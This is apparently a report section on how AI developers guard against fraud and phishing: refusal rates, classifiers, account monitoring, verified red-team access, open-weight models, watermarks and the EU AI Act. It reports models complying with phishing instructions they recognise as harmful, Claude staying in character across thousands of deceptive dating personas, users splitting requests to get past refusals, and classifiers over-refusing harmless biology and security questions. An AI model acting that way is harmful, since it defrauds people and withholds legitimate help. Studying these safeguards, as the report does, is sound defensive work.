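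Many open models do much worse. In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) ran eight of them offline, without the filters that a company can add to its own service. When asked to classify requests, the models recognised up to 96% of the phishing ones. But when given the same requests as instructions, they often complied, in up to 98.5% of cases for voice phishing. Mishra and colleagues call this an "enforcement gap". Mythos 5 behaved similarly when it continued an attack that, when asked, it had described as harmful.

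Public research doesn't seem to include comparable refusal rates for false documents. Vinogradov and Das and colleagues measured how good the image models' forgeries were, not how often the models refused. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, AI agents replaced the names on genuine bank statements with the owner's consent. A fraudster with a stolen statement could have given the agents the same instructions.

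OpenAI has partly moved away from outright refusals. Its "safe completions" approach, introduced in GPT-5, focuses training on whether the answer is safe. The model can then give the harmless part of an answer to a dual-use question. For example, it might explain to a trainer how payment fraud works without writing a ready-to-send message. This doesn't solve the problem for security testers, who need a ready-to-send message just as fraudsters do.

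### Separate classifiers

A classifier is a second AI system that checks for misuse and can stop the main model from answering. Its developer can update it without retraining the main model, and it may block requests whose wording would get the main model to comply. AISI had switched such classifiers off for the July test in which Mythos 5 invented identities.

Developers have put their strictest classifiers on areas other than false identities and documents. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of them detects such a request, an older model answers instead. According to SecurityBrief UK, the classifiers may block a harmless request if it isn't clear enough that the request is safe. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the outside tester Vals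 AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

A classifier for phishing requests can be very accurate without solving the dual-use problem. Mishra and colleagues trained one that was 98.27% accurate on their collection of 70,015 requests. Five language models had labelled the requests by majority vote, with human experts deciding about 4% of cases. The models and experts judged only the text, so the classifier learned to reproduce their judgements about wording. A request from Tolworth's testers for a simulated phishing email would presumably have been labelled "phishing".

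People also ask about phishing for legitimate reasons. The five labelling models wrongly flagged at least 5% of the legitimate requests, often ones about recognising or preventing phishing. Llama 3.1 8B missed fewer than 1% of the phishing requests, but it had the highest rate of false alarms, and a company using it as a filter would have blocked about 26% of the legitimate requests. The rate should be far lower for ordinary traffic, because the legitimate requests in the collection resembled the phishing ones in topic.

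### Monitoring accounts

Some frauds become visible only across many conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas run by Claude, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled an ordinary role-play service's, and no single exchange revealed that users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but Claude stayed in character.

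The studio also hired real people for video calls, about one for every three AI personas. Other companies' models suggested replies for these workers and edited profile pictures, so no developer saw the whole operation. Anthropic closed the accounts and shared its findings with the other developers.

OpenAI has closed similar accounts. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, a Reuters report (Sophia, 2026), describes a fake dating service that used ChatGPT to write its advertisements. The service targeted Indonesian men and, by OpenAI's estimate, probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Other users posed as law firms, real attorneys and American law enforcement officers to deceive people who had already lost money to fraud. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers earlier networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts and translation.

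Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million closed accounts for the second half of 2025. This total is a poor measure of fraud because it includes violations of every kind, and one offender can open thousands of accounts.

Monitoring also makes refusals more effective. In another case from its September report, Anthropic says Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a user in Iran who was building malware and a phishing site. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into smaller tasks. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

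1 − 0.9ⁿ,

or 65% after ten attempts. If the developer closes the account at the fifth refusal, the chance is only 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%, and with a refusal rate of 99% it would be about 5%. A user who rewords each request may do better than this, and one who opens a new account starts again. In a case about biological research, the operator of a banned platform was back within days. The platform also sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

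A legitimate security testing firm may well trigger the same safeguards as an attacker, because it also writes deceptive emails regularly. Google combines automated checks with human review and lets people appeal account restrictions. An appeal may come too late for a two-week test, so testers would rather prove their identity before starting.

### Verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI both relax some safeguards for security professionals who have proved who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and the middle one, Red Team Access, is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs all of the following:

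- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with professional certificates
- a recent test report, statement of work or client reference

Anthropic asks for links to records that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Martin Oakes, the invented engineer, had the same problem with his university's register. A genuine firm already has most of this evidence, while a fraudster would need a year and several accomplices to create it, so this evidence separates the two far better than anything they could write in a request. A fraudster could still steal an approved firm's login or bribe one of its employees, so Anthropic requires strong login security and normally keeps data from members' use to look for abuse. It may also ask for a photograph of an identity document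 and a live selfie, which has the same weaknesses as any remote identity check.

It is less clear how much the programme helps with social engineering. The description of Red Team Access mentions penetration testing, imitating attackers and developing software exploits, but not simulated phishing or invented personas. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full. Work for clients also needs separate approval, and a testing firm would almost always want that approval.

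OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue covers defensive work. Red also covers advanced security assessments, but only organisations can apply for it. With the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reduces refusals only for Red and keeps the standard safeguards for Blue. The terms for its government programme explicitly prohibit phishing. Self-employed testers can't apply for the higher tier at OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks but says they currently take longer. Fraudsters can avoid the application process by running a model on their own computer.

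### Whether open-weight models make this pointless

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Czybik and colleagues used only such models to write their personalised emails, because they assumed that a real attacker would avoid commercial services to stay secret. No developer received the requests, so none could refuse them or close an account. Anyone who downloads a model can also train it further so that it stops refusing requests. Even a ban on a commercial account may come too late. Anthropic closed the account of someone who had used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on a local model and kept working.

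Small open models have already written phishing emails that one in ten recipients clicked on, and nobody can take back the copies of these models that people have downloaded. This is a strong argument against relying on refusals to prevent phishing emails.

Inconvenience still stops some offenders, since running a local model takes some skill and suitable hardware. Many criminals evidently prefer commercial services. The dating studio went to the trouble of buying access to Claude through resellers, and scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that their operations used ChatGPT every day. However, AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that reports of such crimes don't always specify which model the criminals used, so nobody knows what share of fraudsters have moved to local models.

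Unskilled offenders can also pay someone else to do the difficult part. OnlyFake's customers didn't need to know how to forge a passport, and Anthropic mentions a Telegram bot from 2025 that wrote dating messages for other scammers. One skilled person with an open model could supply hundreds of others. But a business like this has to advertise and take payments, which gives police a way to find it, as happened with OnlyFake.

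The safeguards on commercial models seem worth having, though their effect on ordinary phishing is probably small. They should matter more for frauds that need the best models for weeks at a time, because developers have longer to detect them. Developers who find such a fraud can warn others, as Anthropic did with the dating apps. Criminals who use local models leave no record with a developer.

### Marks of origin and Article 50

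A mark of origin is meant to show that content came from an AI model. One kind is a signed record attached to the file, which lists the program that made the content and any later edits. Another is a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect. The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and some websites remove it from every upload. A watermark survives more handling, but heavy editing can damage it, and the recipient needs the right detector.

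Text is harder to mark. In one design, the software secretly divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word and makes the model favour one of them. A detector with the key then counts the favoured words. In unmarked text of T words, about half should be favoured, and a count of f differs from that by

z = (f − 0.5T) ÷ (0.5√T)

standard deviations. If the model picks favoured words 60% of the time, a 100-word email gives a z of 2, which unmarked text also reaches about once in 44 emails. A 1,000-word essay gives 6.3, which would practically never happen by chance. Most phishing emails are short, and rewriting the text weakens the mark further.

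Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a form that software can read. The marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. Providers of systems that talk to people must also ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment gave providers of systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks, reportedly until 2 December 2026.

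The Act exempts much open-source software from its other rules but not from Article 50, though someone who runs an open model may be able to switch the marking off. A company has reason to comply because it faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but Joan Pell was already committing fraud and wouldn't have labelled her letter from the bank.

A mark that survives can still expose a careless forger, but a missing mark means very little, since most genuine photographs and letters don't have one either. If people come to expect labels on AI content, they may trust unlabelled forgeries more. Marking genuine items avoids this problem. Heiding and Lermen recommend cryptographic checks that confirm who sent a message. If Keswick's bank signed its letters, Joan would have needed the bank's secret key to forge one, just as a passport forger needs the government's.

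Article 50 of the EU AI Act may restrict testers more than criminals. If testers in the EU ring an employee using a manager's cloned voice, the manager's consent doesn't remove the duty to disclose the deepfake. The Act exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, but it doesn't mention private security tests. It is unclear whether the exemption could cover a test that banking law requires. Testers could avoid the question by having a person make the call without a cloned voice.

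### What researchers should withhold

Researchers who study these safeguards also face a dual-use problem, because the details that let others check an experiment can also help a criminal repeat it. They differ in what they share and with whom. Mishra and colleagues give their collection of requests only to people whose identity they have verified. Heiding and Lermen plan to release all relevant code and data from their test of refusals. Czybik and colleagues printed their instructions to the models in an appendix.

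The risk of publishing a detail depends on how much it adds to what criminals already have. Czybik and colleagues deliberately avoided elaborate instructions and used models that anyone can download, so their appendix probably gives a capable attacker little help. A request that reliably defeats a current commercial model's safeguards is more dangerous, since it works for people with no skill. Researchers can report such a request to the developer and publish its exact wording after a fix. That approach doesn't work for open-weight models, because old copies stay in use and the request still works on them.

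Withholding the test requests, however, makes the results harder to interpret. If Heiding and Lermen had published only their percentages, readers couldn't have known that some of the requests might have had innocent purposes. A reasonable compromise is to publish the number and type of requests, the scoring rules and the results for each model, and to give the exact wording to other researchers who apply for it. But checking applicants takes time and may exclude good researchers who don't work for a known institution.

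Material that would mainly help offenders or expose victims should stay private. This includes templates for identity documents, profiles that models write about real people, and complete, working systems for sending phishing messages. Anthropic's report on the dating apps follows a similar principle. It names the apps and their web addresses, which helps others block them, but Anthropic privately sent Apple and Google the details of how the apps evaded app-store review.
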